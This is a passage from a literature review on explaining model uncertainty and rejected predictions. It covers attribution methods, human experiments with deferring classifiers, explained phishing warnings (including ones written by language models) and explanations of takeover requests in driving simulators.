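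Most later methods adapt tools for explaining predictions. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, describe one by Bley and colleagues that runs several versions of a model, explains each version's prediction, and measures how much each feature's contribution varies. Suppose three versions of a phishing filter read the calendar invitation:

| Version | Contribution of sender | Contribution of phone number |
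|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.0003 | 0.06 |

An ordinary explanation would rank the sender first because it contributes most to the average prediction, but the uncertainty attribution ranks the phone number first because the versions disagree about it. An analyst would learn more from the phone number. However, the method treats each feature separately, so it leaves out uncertainty that comes from how two features vary together.

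Researchers distinguish doubt due to noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) from doubt due to a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). These roughly correspond to ambiguity and novelty. Disagreement between versions mostly measures a lack of knowledge. If all three versions gave the parcel notice a 50% probability of phishing, the variance would be zero and the method would find no doubt to explain, even though the mail is highly ambiguous. To explain doubt due to noise, Schiller and colleagues describe a method by Iversen and colleagues that adds an output to the model to predict how noisy each case is, then explains that output. A filter that rejects mail for both reasons may need both methods.

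### Reconstruction error as an explanation

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, get the doubt and its explanation from the same calculation. Their method, egRUE, compresses a patient's data, rebuilds them and measures the error in each feature. It assumes that a model trained on similar patients would rebuild the data well. It then weights each error by the feature's importance to the prediction:

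uncertainty = sum of (rebuilding error × importance) over all features

Each term in the sum is that feature's share of the doubt, so the explanation always adds up to the score.

In one example, a lung cancer model wrongly predicted cancer for a 71-year-old man. The uncertainty was 0.916, and 0.48 of it came from the fact that he smoked. An oncologist commented that the model needed data on how much he smoked, not just whether he did. A missing fact like this could help a reviewer settle an ambiguous case, although we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

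The weighting can cause novelty rejection to miss unfamiliar inputs, because a feature with no effect on the prediction has zero importance and adds nothing to the doubt, however strange its value. Suppose the invitation's phone number has a rebuilding error of 0.9 but an importance of only 0.02, because the filter has learned to rely on links. The phone number adds 0.018 to the doubt, while a sender with an error of 0.2 and an importance of 0.6 adds 0.12. The explanation would point to the sender, and the total might be too low for a rejection.

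egRUE still separated familiar retina and blood cell images from unfamiliar ones better than the seven methods Wang and colleagues compared it with. In a small user study, five medical experts judged nine predictions about blood cells, first with an uncertainty score and then with an explanation of it. With only the score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers. The explanations generally lowered their confidence in wrong predictions that had a high uncertainty score. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with a low score. In four of the 15 answers about these, the experts became more confident in the wrong prediction because the explanation matched their own doubts.

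### Scoring the attributions

Schiller and colleagues compared uncertainty attributions on eight measures, using wine data with 11 features and images of handwritten digits. One measure is whether a feature moves up the ranking when its value is made very unusual. A feature that moves from fourth place to first scores (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Three methods that work backwards through the network scored about 0.7 on the wine data. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that test many altered inputs, scored about −0.5 and −2.0, so the altered feature usually moved down. Schiller and colleagues expected this because random sampling breaks an assumption of the approach.

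On the digit images, every method had a negative score. Small patches tended to fall in the ranking after the researchers inverted their colours. Schiller and colleagues could not tell whether the attributions or the test was flawed. Either way, the result gives little reason to trust these methods to find the unfamiliar part of an image.

The choice of measure also affects which method looks best. On the wine data, SHAP was the best at giving similar attributions to similar inputs but among the worst on most other measures. When the researchers repeated the SHAP calculation on the same input, the attributions had a similarity of 0.96 on one measure, but agreement between the feature rankings was close to zero. An analyst who reads only the top few features would see a different explanation each time.

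### When ordinary explanations become unreliable

It would be risky for a system to skip all this and give the analyst an ordinary explanation of its most likely label. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) found that ordinary explanations are least reliable where the model lacks knowledge.

They sorted test cases from three data sets (wine, beans and rice) into thirds by how much the trees in a random forest disagreed about them. They then added slight noise to each case and compared the SHAP rankings of its features before and after. The rankings were most stable in the third with the least disagreement, slightly less stable in the middle third, and much less stable in the third with the most disagreement.

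Another test checked whether the explanations named relevant features. The researchers added as many as ten columns of random numbers for every real feature and retrained the model. These columns contained no information, so a good explanation should ignore them. The explanations shifted substantially towards the random columns for cases where the model lacked knowledge, but stayed more focused on real features for the other cases.

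A third test replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values. The prediction changed much less when the model lacked knowledge, which Mikriukov and colleagues take as a sign that SHAP had ranked the wrong features highest. That may be only part of the reason, because a confident prediction can also change more.

None of the tests used a reject option or security data, and disagreement between trees can also be high for ambiguous inputs. Even so, a reject option sends analysts many of the cases least like the model's training data. If each case comes with an ordinary explanation of the likely label, analysts will see the explanations most likely to include irrelevant features.

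Mikriukov and colleagues suggest withholding explanations when the model lacks knowledge. When they withheld half the explanations, the share of the remaining explanations that were stable rose from about 81% to 99.6% on the bean data, but only from about 64% to 73.5% on the wine data. They attribute the weaker result to noisy wine ratings. Withholding also saves computing time, but it would leave many rejected cases without an explanation. They also suggest using slower, more thorough methods on those cases, but did not test whether this would make the explanations reliable.

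### Rejecting inputs that the system can't explain well

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* describes a system that goes further and withholds a prediction if the explanation for it is poor. The system uses a second model, trained on people's ratings of explanations and their judgements about which features are relevant, to estimate how people would rate a new explanation. If the estimate is too low, the system rejects the input.

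This could catch confident predictions that rest on irrelevant features, which a certainty score might miss. For example, if a filter was going to block an email because of its font, the email would go to an analyst instead. But people can only judge whether an explanation looks sensible. They may rate an explanation highly if it matches their expectations, even if it misrepresents the model. The four answers in the blood cell study show how such a match can mislead experts. The approach would also reject some correct predictions, which would add to the analysts' work.

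### Road scenes

The images in these tests showed digits, tomato leaves, retinas and blood cells, usually with one subject filling the frame. None showed road scenes. The leaf images gave the same general result as the tables of measurements. When the model lacked knowledge, its explanations were diffuse even on clean images, and they changed more when the researchers added noise.

CADE's explanations would not transfer easily to a car's camera, because copying pixels from a picture of a lorry into a picture of a carnival float produces a jumble, whereas copying a permission from one app to another makes sense. A version of DREAM's named behaviours, such as "has wheels" or "is moving with the traffic", might work better. Somebody would have to choose and label these in advance, though, and the list might not cover the objects that make the system uncertain. A heat map could at least show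 an engineer whether the uncertainty came from the float or from glare on the lens, but the digit tests suggest checking it first on images where the engineer already knows which part is unfamiliar.

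## Experiments with people given undecided cases and email warnings

Computer tests can check whether an explanation is correct, but not whether it helps the person who has to decide the case. A few experiments have studied what people do after a model declines to decide, varying whether they were told about the deferral, the model's prediction or its general policy on giving advice. Researchers have tested explanations more often in email warnings, which usually tell people that an email is malicious.

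### Telling people that a model deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people to look for animals in photographs that a system had deferred. Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti took the photographs, and about seven in ten are empty because heat or wind set off the camera. A group of models scored each photograph for whether it showed an animal, and the system deferred to a person when the score fell within a middle band. The researchers set the band to cover 1% of photographs, so a person would check about 1,000 a month instead of 109,000. That would take at most about three hours instead of about 300.

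The researchers chose 80 deferred photographs for the experiment. Half showed an animal, and the model had classified half of the 80 correctly. The 198 participants, recruited online, first read about the model and practised on ten examples, one of which the model had got wrong. They then judged 20 photographs with each of four messages. The instructions did not reveal that the model had deferred on all 80.

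| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 57% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues published.) When people saw no prediction, telling them that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Seeing a prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over photographs with and without the deferral notice. Both differences were statistically significant.

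Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the notice as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. This is still a guess, because the researchers did not record how long people took. If it is right, the notice may do little for an analyst whose queue contains only undecided emails, since the analyst already knows they are all difficult.

Sargeant and colleagues left open whether to withhold an uncertain prediction or show it with a warning flag. Here, withholding the prediction led to decisions about three points better than flagging it did.

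An individual volunteer was right 96% of the time on the photographs that Bondi and colleagues used to set the band. An owner who assumed the same accuracy on deferred cases would badly underestimate the harm from reviewers' mistakes.

### Why people and the model fail on the same photographs

An animal that is far away, camouflaged or partly outside the frame can be hard for both people and models to detect. When people saw no prediction, they correctly judged 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. People's ratings also tended to rise with the model's scores, although the correlation was weak (0.27).

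This overlap helps to explain why the predictions did more harm than good. When the model was right about a photograph, about two-thirds of people's answers already matched its prediction, so the prediction could correct only the remaining third. When the model was wrong, about half of people's answers were right, and the prediction could mislead people on any of those. Compared with no message, showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing at random.

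Showing the model's prediction also raised people's agreement with it more when they had little confidence in their own answer (11.6 points) than when they had more (4.5 points). A reject option is likely to send people many cases they are unsure about.

The harm depends on how often the model is right on deferred cases. Bondi and colleagues fixed this share at 50% in the experiment, but in their full test collection the model was right on 57.7% of deferred photographs. At that rate, showing the prediction would have lowered accuracy by only about 0.7 points compared with no message. It would have helped only if the model had been right on more than 63% of deferred cases. An owner could estimate this share from past reviews before deciding whether reviewers should see predictions.

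The participants who judged photographs had only the image that the model saw, whereas someone who receives a parcel notice by email also knows whether they ordered anything. The recipient's mistakes should therefore overlap less with the filter's, and they may be more confident in their own judgement. An analyst who sees only the text and the link is closer to the participants' position.

Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern with every kind of data or level of expertise. They also gave the task to two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs. The deferral notice helped both, but the two messages interacted slightly differently for them than in the main pattern.

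### Withholding advice without giving a reason

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how withheld advice affects people's response to later advice. Participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI adviser and could then change their choice.

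One group got advice every time. The other group read that the adviser would make a recommendation when it judged that this would help. On two of questions three to six, this group saw only "No advice available." Everyone got advice on the last two questions, and Wolczynski and colleagues measured how often people changed their answer to the recommended one. After exclusions, the analysis covered 455 people. The roughly 30% who rated their financial skills highest counted as experts.

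| Participants | Accepted later advice: adviser always answered | Accepted later advice: adviser sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| 115 self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| 340 others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the others was not statistically significant on its own. The difference between the experts' and the others' responses was significant, but its size is uncertain. One analysis put it at 20.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points.

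Withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance among the experts. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at questions where an expert's first choice was wrong. Before the two groups were treated differently, acceptance was 60.6% in the group with withheld advice and 56.7% in the other. Afterwards it was 67.2% and 41.4%, respectively. These figures come from only 182 answers.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to a lighter mental burden. Experts rated the burden at 2.14 on a five-point scale when the adviser sometimes withheld advice, and at 2.64 when it always answered. Other participants rated it at about 2.81 in both cases. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference. They found no remaining direct effect, but they modelled any such effect as the same for both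 groups, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

We can learn little from the experiment about explaining rejections. People read a general policy at the start but got no reason for any particular rejection. The computer also chose at random which questions would go without advice, so "No advice available" was unrelated to a question's difficulty. Wolczynski and colleagues did this to separate the experience of a selective adviser from the effects of any particular rule for withholding advice. With a real reject option, a reviewer most needs to know how rejection relates to difficulty.

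All the advice was also correct, so accepting it could not do harm. If a mail filter that sometimes abstains makes experienced staff more willing to accept its other verdicts, that will help only when those verdicts are right.

### Explaining uncertainty and teaching people about errors

A fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026) came closer to explaining why a system declined to decide. One group of participants saw the sources of an AI system's uncertainty, and some said they used these to judge when to trust the system less. Participants who trusted the system less also tended to rely more on the underlying evidence, but the correlation was modest (−0.29). Explaining a filter's doubt about an undecided email would be valuable if it likewise led the reviewer to check the evidence. In the experiment, however, the AI still gave a verdict that participants could accept or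 resist.

People can also learn in advance where a model tends to fail. In Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, participants worked through selected questions, saw whether they and the AI had been right, and wrote down a lesson about when to rely on it. About half correctly identified where the AI made errors, and those participants then did better. A phishing filter's owner could use similar training to teach analysts that the filter handles phone-number lures badly. This would also help with mail that the filter classifies wrongly, because analysts get an explanation only when it declines to decide.

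### Email warnings and where people see them

Trials of email warnings usually report the click-through rate, the share of people who follow a suspicious link despite the warning.

Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, gave 701 people an inbox with ten emails, three of which contained phishing links. To avoid making people suspicious, the researchers told them the task was to check whether links worked. People saw either no warning or one of six designs. The warnings beside a link were headed "Fake Website, Don't Click!" and showed the link's real address. In some versions, the original link stopped working, so people could continue only by clicking the address in the warning.

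| Warning | Clicks on phishing links |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Banner above the mail | 44.0% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 33.7% |
| Beside the link, appears when the mouse is over it | 30.4% |
| Beside the link, always visible, original link disabled | 15.6% |
| Full page in the browser after a click | 11.8% |
| Beside the link, appears when the mouse is over it, original link disabled | 8.7% |

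The warnings had similar wording, so most of the difference came from where people saw them and whether they could ignore them. The browser warning may seem more effective than it is, because people who were checking links had little reason to continue past a warning page.

People in every group clicked on links in harmless mail about equally often. But no harmless link had a warning, so the experiment did not test false alarms. This is a serious gap for undecided mail, where warnings would often appear on harmless messages.

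Of the 89 participants who suggested improvements, ten asked for an explanation of why the link or email was suspicious. Five of the 23 people who reported clicking on a phishing link said they were curious about where it went. Petelka and colleagues suggest that a specific reason could satisfy this curiosity, but they did not test one.

### Warnings that give reasons

Desolda, Ardito and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations in warning dialogs to help users defend against phishing attacks*, compared warnings that gave reasons with those of Chrome, Firefox and Edge. The 150 people they surveyed found most of the explanations understandable, and the warnings showed some potential to keep people away from malicious sites. Later papers disagree about how strong this result was. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) describes the improvement over generic warnings as minimal and criticises the reasons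 for covering only features of the web address. Another, which Desolda co-wrote, describes the warnings as clearer and more effective than those in the browsers.

*Enhancing Phishing Defenses* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it measures clicks. Warnings that gave reasons based on features of the email reduced the click rate on phishing links to 11.8%, compared with 20.8% for a generic warning. The difference was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.032).

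*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a large, long-running trial within an organisation that compared short warnings, detailed warnings and no warning on simulated phishing mail. Both kinds of warning greatly reduced clicks and dangerous actions, but the detailed ones were no better than the short ones. This result may be compatible with that of Greco and colleagues, whose warnings appeared in a dialog that interrupted the user. The organisation placed its warnings on top of the mail, as is common in industry, and users may have been less likely to read the reasons there.

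The accuracy of a warning may matter more than its wording. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with 438 students that varied four features of a warning system. Accuracy had the most influence. More accurate warnings helped students catch more threats with fewer false alarms and made them more likely to follow the advice. A filter that attaches a warning to every undecided email would produce many false alarms, which could make people less willing to follow its other warnings.

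Giving reasons might help people recognise those false alarms. Buono, Desolda and colleagues (2023), in *Let warnings interrupt the interaction and explain*, report that explanations helped prevent people from discarding genuine mail that carried a mistaken warning. The next experiment is a reason to treat that result with caution.

### Reasons written by language models

In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write the explanations in phishing warnings as well as experts could. The experiment had 750 participants in five groups of 150, one of which came from the earlier study by Greco and colleagues. Participants used a simulated inbox with 14 emails and believed they were testing a new mail program. A warning appeared if they clicked a link in either of two phishing emails, or in one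 genuine email that the researchers had flagged on purpose.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B (both since superseded) each wrote reasons in two styles. One style described a suspicious feature and the harm that could follow. The other, counterfactual style described what would have made the email safe, such as a link to Instagram's real address instead of a string of numbers.

Claude's feature-based reasons had a click rate of 9.4% across all three emails, about the same as the 9.9% for those written by experts. The rate for Llama's feature-based reasons was about 14.6%, even though people found its warnings easier to understand than the experts'. The differences between individual groups were not statistically significant. Every group received a reason, so the experiment did not test whether a reason is better than none.

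The two styles produced these rates when the results for both models were combined:

| Style of reason | Continued to a phishing link | Continued to the genuine link |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious feature | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Counterfactual | 12.0% | 10.0% |

A good warning should produce a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second, and Cau and colleagues use the same standard. By that standard, counterfactuals did slightly worse on genuine mail because more people gave up on it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.29), so neither style has a demonstrated advantage. Yet Cau and colleagues credit counterfactuals in their abstract with reducing false-positive rates, and recommend using them where false alarms are common.

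More importantly, nearly nine in ten people turned back from the genuine link, about the same share as turned back from the phishing links. The reasons seem to have persuaded people to obey the warning without helping them notice when it was wrong.

The text about the genuine email suggests why. The email had a link labelled "protect your account" that led to Facebook. Claude's feature-based warning said that the link might not lead where it seemed to, and that attackers use this trick to imitate Facebook and steal passwords. The observation about the link was reasonable, but the conclusion was false. A reader who knew little about web addresses would have had trouble separating the two.

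These counterfactuals also differ from the ones software computes by changing an input until the system decides. The researchers chose the feature and asked the language model to write about it, and nobody checked whether changing that feature would have changed a classifier's output. During selection, some models produced false or vague reasons. Cau and colleagues therefore recommend that software check each reason against the email before anyone sees it.

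Repetition could weaken any of these warnings. In several of the groups, people who rated the warnings one point more familiar on a five-point scale had about two to three times the odds of clicking. A filter that sends one person many undecided emails would soon make its explanations familiar.

Smaller studies add little about behaviour. *APOLLO* (2024) introduced the tool that Cau and colleagues adapted to write their reasons, and asked 20 people what they thought of its warnings. *PiMRef* (2025) gave ten people emails with highlighted reasons and ten others the same emails without the reasons. Participants could answer "unsure", but the researchers counted this as a mistake. That scoring would suit undecided mail poorly, because an unsure reviewer may be right to ask a colleague.

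### Warnings about mail of unknown risk

Cau and colleagues note that when a filter classifies an email as phishing with low confidence, most systems deliver it with a warning and leave the decision to the user. But a heading such as "Fake Website, Don't Click!" does not convey that uncertainty. In the experiments with simulated inboxes, the researchers chose which emails would carry a warning, so there were no certainty scores or rejections to explain.

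The closest exception is TORPEDO, a browser extension that shows a small box when the mouse is over a link. *Better Together* (Berens, Schaub and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 409 people, both on its own and with a five-minute training video. TORPEDO marks a link as low risk if it leads to one of the country's most visited sites or a site the user has visited at least twice. It marks every other link as an unknown risk, with a grey frame instead of a red one. The box asks the user to check the address, and the link stays disabled for three seconds.

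TORPEDO adds a warning triangle if it detects a possible trick, such as a mismatch between the visible address and the real one. The frame stays grey because a mismatch can have an innocent cause, and the user still has to decide. This warning is close to an undecided mail with a reason attached. TORPEDO shows the plain grey box when it does not recognise the site, which resembles a novelty rejection.

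TORPEDO helped people tell phishing from genuine mail better than the video did, and using both worked best. The benefit of adding the video suggests that people need some background knowledge to use a warning that leaves the decision to them. But the experiment did not test the effect of giving a reason for an unknown link, because the groups differed in whether they had the tool and the video. The triangle appears only on links with a possible trick, so comparing links with and without it would mix the effect of the reason with that of the trick. TORPEDO also uses lists and fixed rules and has no learned certainty score.

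### Could a counterfactual mislead like a prediction?

None of these experiments tested counterfactual explanations of rejections, but together they suggest that a counterfactual that reveals which way the system leaned may mislead a reviewer, just as showing its prediction does. For the parcel notice, the nearest counterfactual points towards a block, so an unsure analyst may wrongly block the notice if it is genuine.

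The direction in which a prediction pushes reviewers matters more when errors have unequal costs. In the earlier cost example, "legitimate" is the more probable class for all the mail sent to a human, so showing the filter's prediction would always push reviewers towards delivery. At a 30% probability of phishing, review already cost slightly more than blocking (0.8 against 0.7). If the prediction made reviewers miss another 8.7 of every hundred phishing mails, the same shift as in the wildlife experiment, review would cost about 1.06.

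Bondi and colleagues' results also limit this inference. Accuracy fell to 41.9% only when people saw the model's wrong prediction without the deferral notice, and stayed close to 50% when they saw both. Anyone who reads an explanation of a rejection knows that the system declined to decide, so the harm should be closer to the smaller loss among people who saw both. A counterfactual also contains more information than a prediction. It might direct an analyst to the link, and a quick check of the link could show whether the email is phishing.

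However, text can be more persuasive than a bare prediction. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants could switch from their own answer to an AI suggestion. Among those without experience of AI, 76.7% switched to a correct suggestion that came with a text explanation, and 73.3% switched to an incorrect one. The explanation did little to help them distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones. People with experience of AI distinguished them better, switching to 51.1% of correct suggestions and 36.9% of incorrect ones.

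Showing both sides may reduce the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people on AI answers that were right half the time, and measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was very high when people saw an explanation in favour of the answer, and lowest when they saw points for and against it. This is a reason to give an analyst a counterfactual in each direction. The analyst could still see that blocking the parcel notice needed the smaller change, so a designer might leave out the sizes of the changes or put the two outcomes in random order.

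### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compared different explanations of the same rejection. Bondi and colleagues told people that a model had deferred but not why. Wolczynski and colleagues left it to future work to study other ways of accounting for withheld advice, including expressing uncertainty and giving no explanation.

A simple experiment could compare these explanations by giving several groups the same undecided mail, with a notice that the filter had declined to decide. One group would get only the notice, another would also get the word "ambiguous" or "novel", a third the nearest counterfactual, and a fourth a counterfactual in each direction. Researchers would need to report results separately for mail where the filter leaned the wrong way, since an average could hide the harm. They should also record how long people take and let them ask for more information,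 such as whether the addressee had ordered a parcel.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If the bare notice gave 62% accuracy, as in the wildlife experiment, and an explanation raised it to 67%, researchers would need about 1,400 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person judged 20 emails, each group would need at least 70 people, and probably more, because one person's judgements are not fully independent of each other.

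## Simulator experiments on explaining takeover requests

A driver who gets a takeover request may have only a few seconds to respond, unlike someone reviewing an email that a phishing filter declined to classify. Taking in a reason for the request uses up some of that time. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in driving simulators, where a badly timed explanation cannot hurt anyone.

### From the alert to stable driving

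*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about cars that drive themselves but need a human ready to take over. It defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees, or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%, as this input.

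An analysis of 520 takeover cases in the review gives an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. For 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers the average is only 1.14 seconds, perhaps because many of those drivers were testers who were already watching the road. Times also vary a lot within each study:

| Drivers and situation | Average takeover time | Standard deviation |
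|---|---|---|
| Watching a video, visual and vibrating alert | 1.88 s | 0.80 s |
| Young, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Young, no other task, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Young, reading | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Old, reading | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

Distributions of takeover times usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a car designed for the average driver would give many people too little time to take over.

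The first input may come before the driver has understood the scene. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites research on how much time is enough for each stage of a takeover. Drivers need 3 to 4 seconds to look at the road, and 7 to 8 seconds to get their hands and feet in place and confirm the takeover. They need 12 to 15 seconds from the request to take a first glance at the mirror and instruments, and about 40 seconds to gain stable control of the car. These are generous allowances, so they don't match the averages in the table, but a driver who brakes after three seconds has probably not checked the mirror.

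The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the car can no longer cope. Experiments often use 7 seconds, and the recommendations that Liang and colleagues collected range from 5 to 15 seconds. In heavy traffic, a driver two standard deviations slower than the average in the table would take 5.9 seconds to make the first input, leaving about one second of a 7-second budget for the manoeuvre. At 150 words a minute, a three-word reason takes just over a second to speak and a 20-word reason takes eight. A much longer budget would allow a longer explanation, but Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

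### Reasons given after the request

Körber and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment closest to the question. Forty participants experienced three takeover requests in a simulator, some with more obvious causes than others, and half of the participants got an explanation afterwards. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) note in *Look who's talking now* that the explanations did not significantly increase trust, but people felt they understood the system and the reasons for the requests better.

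That feeling is weaker evidence than a test of whether they could predict the next request. After a takeover at roadworks, trust fell in the group that received explanations. This may not be a bad result, since someone who learns that the car can't handle roadworks has good reason to trust it less near them. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

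### What the car is doing and why

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students steered, but the car braked by itself for sudden obstacles such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

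Students who heard only about the braking drove worst, crossing the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the cause drove best, with an average of 1.06 crossings, but reported the most negative feelings. Students who heard only the cause drove no differently from those who heard nothing, although messages that included a cause made people more accepting of the car. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully.

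The driving result could be due to chance. Only one of six safety measures, road-edge excursions, showed a significant effect, and the chance of at least one result this strong among six independent measures is about 6% even if the messages do nothing. The result also may not apply to takeover requests, because the car acted for the driver, whereas a takeover request tells the driver to act. If it does apply, it favours a message with both the instruction and the cause, such as "Take over, obstacle ahead", over either one alone.

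### A reason ahead of the request

Du and colleagues compared explanations given before and after a car acted. Each of their 32 participants took four simulated drives of six to eight minutes in a car that never needed a human driver. On one drive, the car explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On another, it explained them within a second afterward, for example "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." On a third, it asked for permission, and on the fourth, it gave no explanation.

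Participants trusted the car most when it explained an action before taking it. Explaining afterward did not clearly increase trust compared with giving no explanation, and the drives did not differ significantly in anxiety or mental workload. Du and colleagues think the weak effect of late explanations is why Körber and colleagues found no increase in trust. But the driving events also differed with each kind of explanation, which may account for some of the difference in trust. The drive with late explanations included a truck that stopped abruptly, while the drive with early explanations included a reroute around reported traffic.

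Wiehr and colleagues tested timing with actual takeover requests. Their 23 participants, aged 21 to 29, played a number game on a tablet while the simulated car drove. A beep 15 seconds before a construction zone told them to take over, with another vehicle behaving dangerously nearby. Each person experienced four versions:

| What the driver heard | Average rank (1 = best) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
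|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then the reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| General notice, then the beep 15 s later | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Notice with the reason, then the beep 15 s later | 1.70 | 5.35 |

The early notice mattered more than the reason. Adding a reason did not significantly improve the ranking, with or without the early notice. Time pressure was by far the lowest with the notice alone, and adding the reason seems to have removed most of that benefit. Eight people complained that the early notice with the reason took too long or gave too much information.

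The reason was very long. One version, translated into English, has 35 words about an erratic red car, its recent lane changes, the possible state of its driver and the construction zone. At 150 words a minute it would last 14 seconds, almost the whole time between the beep and the zone. One participant understood the beep but then forgot to take over "because the explanation distracted me". The experiment is good evidence against giving a long reason during a takeover, but it doesn't show that a short one would distract people. Wiehr and colleagues report preferences and ratings, not takeover times or steering.

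Later work also favours early preparation. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, showed 60 people simulated takeovers online. People felt more prepared and better understood the reason for a takeover request when an alert about the car's uncertainty came before it. But the alert only modestly reduced the difficulty of switching from another task, and an online study can't measure how well people would have steered. For scheduled takeovers, *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested requests that build up in stages. Performance improved most for women and for people who waited for the final command before responding.

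A car can give an early reason only if it can predict far enough ahead that it will need help. At 50 km/h, 30 seconds of notice means predicting the problem more than 400 metres away. This is feasible for mapped roadworks or a bank of fog, but a classifier may not detect an upright shape at the kerb until a few seconds before the car reaches it. Wiehr and colleagues accept that sudden hazards need a different kind of notification. For most rejections, an early reason could describe only the conditions that make a rejection more likely.

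### A brief cue with the request

When there is no time for an early notice, a few words may still help. In *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave 31 people in a simulator 7 seconds to take over. Some messages began with "An accident ahead" and then mentioned how slowing down affects collisions, while others mentioned only the effect. Drivers took about 2.5 seconds to take over when the message left out the accident, and about 0.9 seconds less when it was included. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.75 seconds either way, so the true gain could be very small.

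The braking may have contributed to this gain. Zhang and colleagues write that in the version without the accident, the experimenter pressed the brake as the message appeared, to imitate a car slowing by itself. If the experimenter braked only in that version, those drivers had less need to hurry. The road also had no other traffic, and no other task distracted the participants.

*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* reports an experiment in which 45 people watched videos of a car on a road. Takeovers were better with task-specific cues than with generic ones, but the advantage shrank when participants had to make another decision between the cue and the takeover. A task-specific cue may therefore help a driver less if they also have to deal with a second alert.

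In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) compared eight information displays with no display in an online study of 225 people. Abstract information about the scene made people feel better informed, by their own ratings, but did not improve their measured awareness of the situation.

### A full account afterwards

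Once the driver has the car under control, or has parked, a long explanation no longer distracts from the road. It could include the camera image, whether the object was ambiguous or novel to the classifier, and what the car did next. Research on other AI systems gives some support for this. *Timing Matters* reports an experiment in which explanations before an action helped people anticipate bias, and explanations afterwards helped them understand what had happened. People who got both judged more accurately how far to trust the system.

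Drivers may want a full account after the trip most when the car has acted against them. Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that drivers looked at the car's display more often when the car took control away than when it only blocked their input. But the information drivers look for may not help them next time. The late explanations that Du and colleagues tested were single sentences delivered in a moving car, so their poor results are weak evidence about a full account after the trip. To be useful, that account would have to improve the driver's response to a later request, perhaps days afterwards, and these experiments all ended too soon to measure that.

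### Naming the hazard or the system's limit

Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, tested explanations that name a limit of the system rather than a hazard such as an accident ahead. The 54 participants were mostly students. A coloured light in the car turned from green to yellow to red as the simulated system's uncertainty rose. Half the groups also saw a short text when the light was red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". In the most difficult scenes, a takeover request followed with only three seconds to spare.

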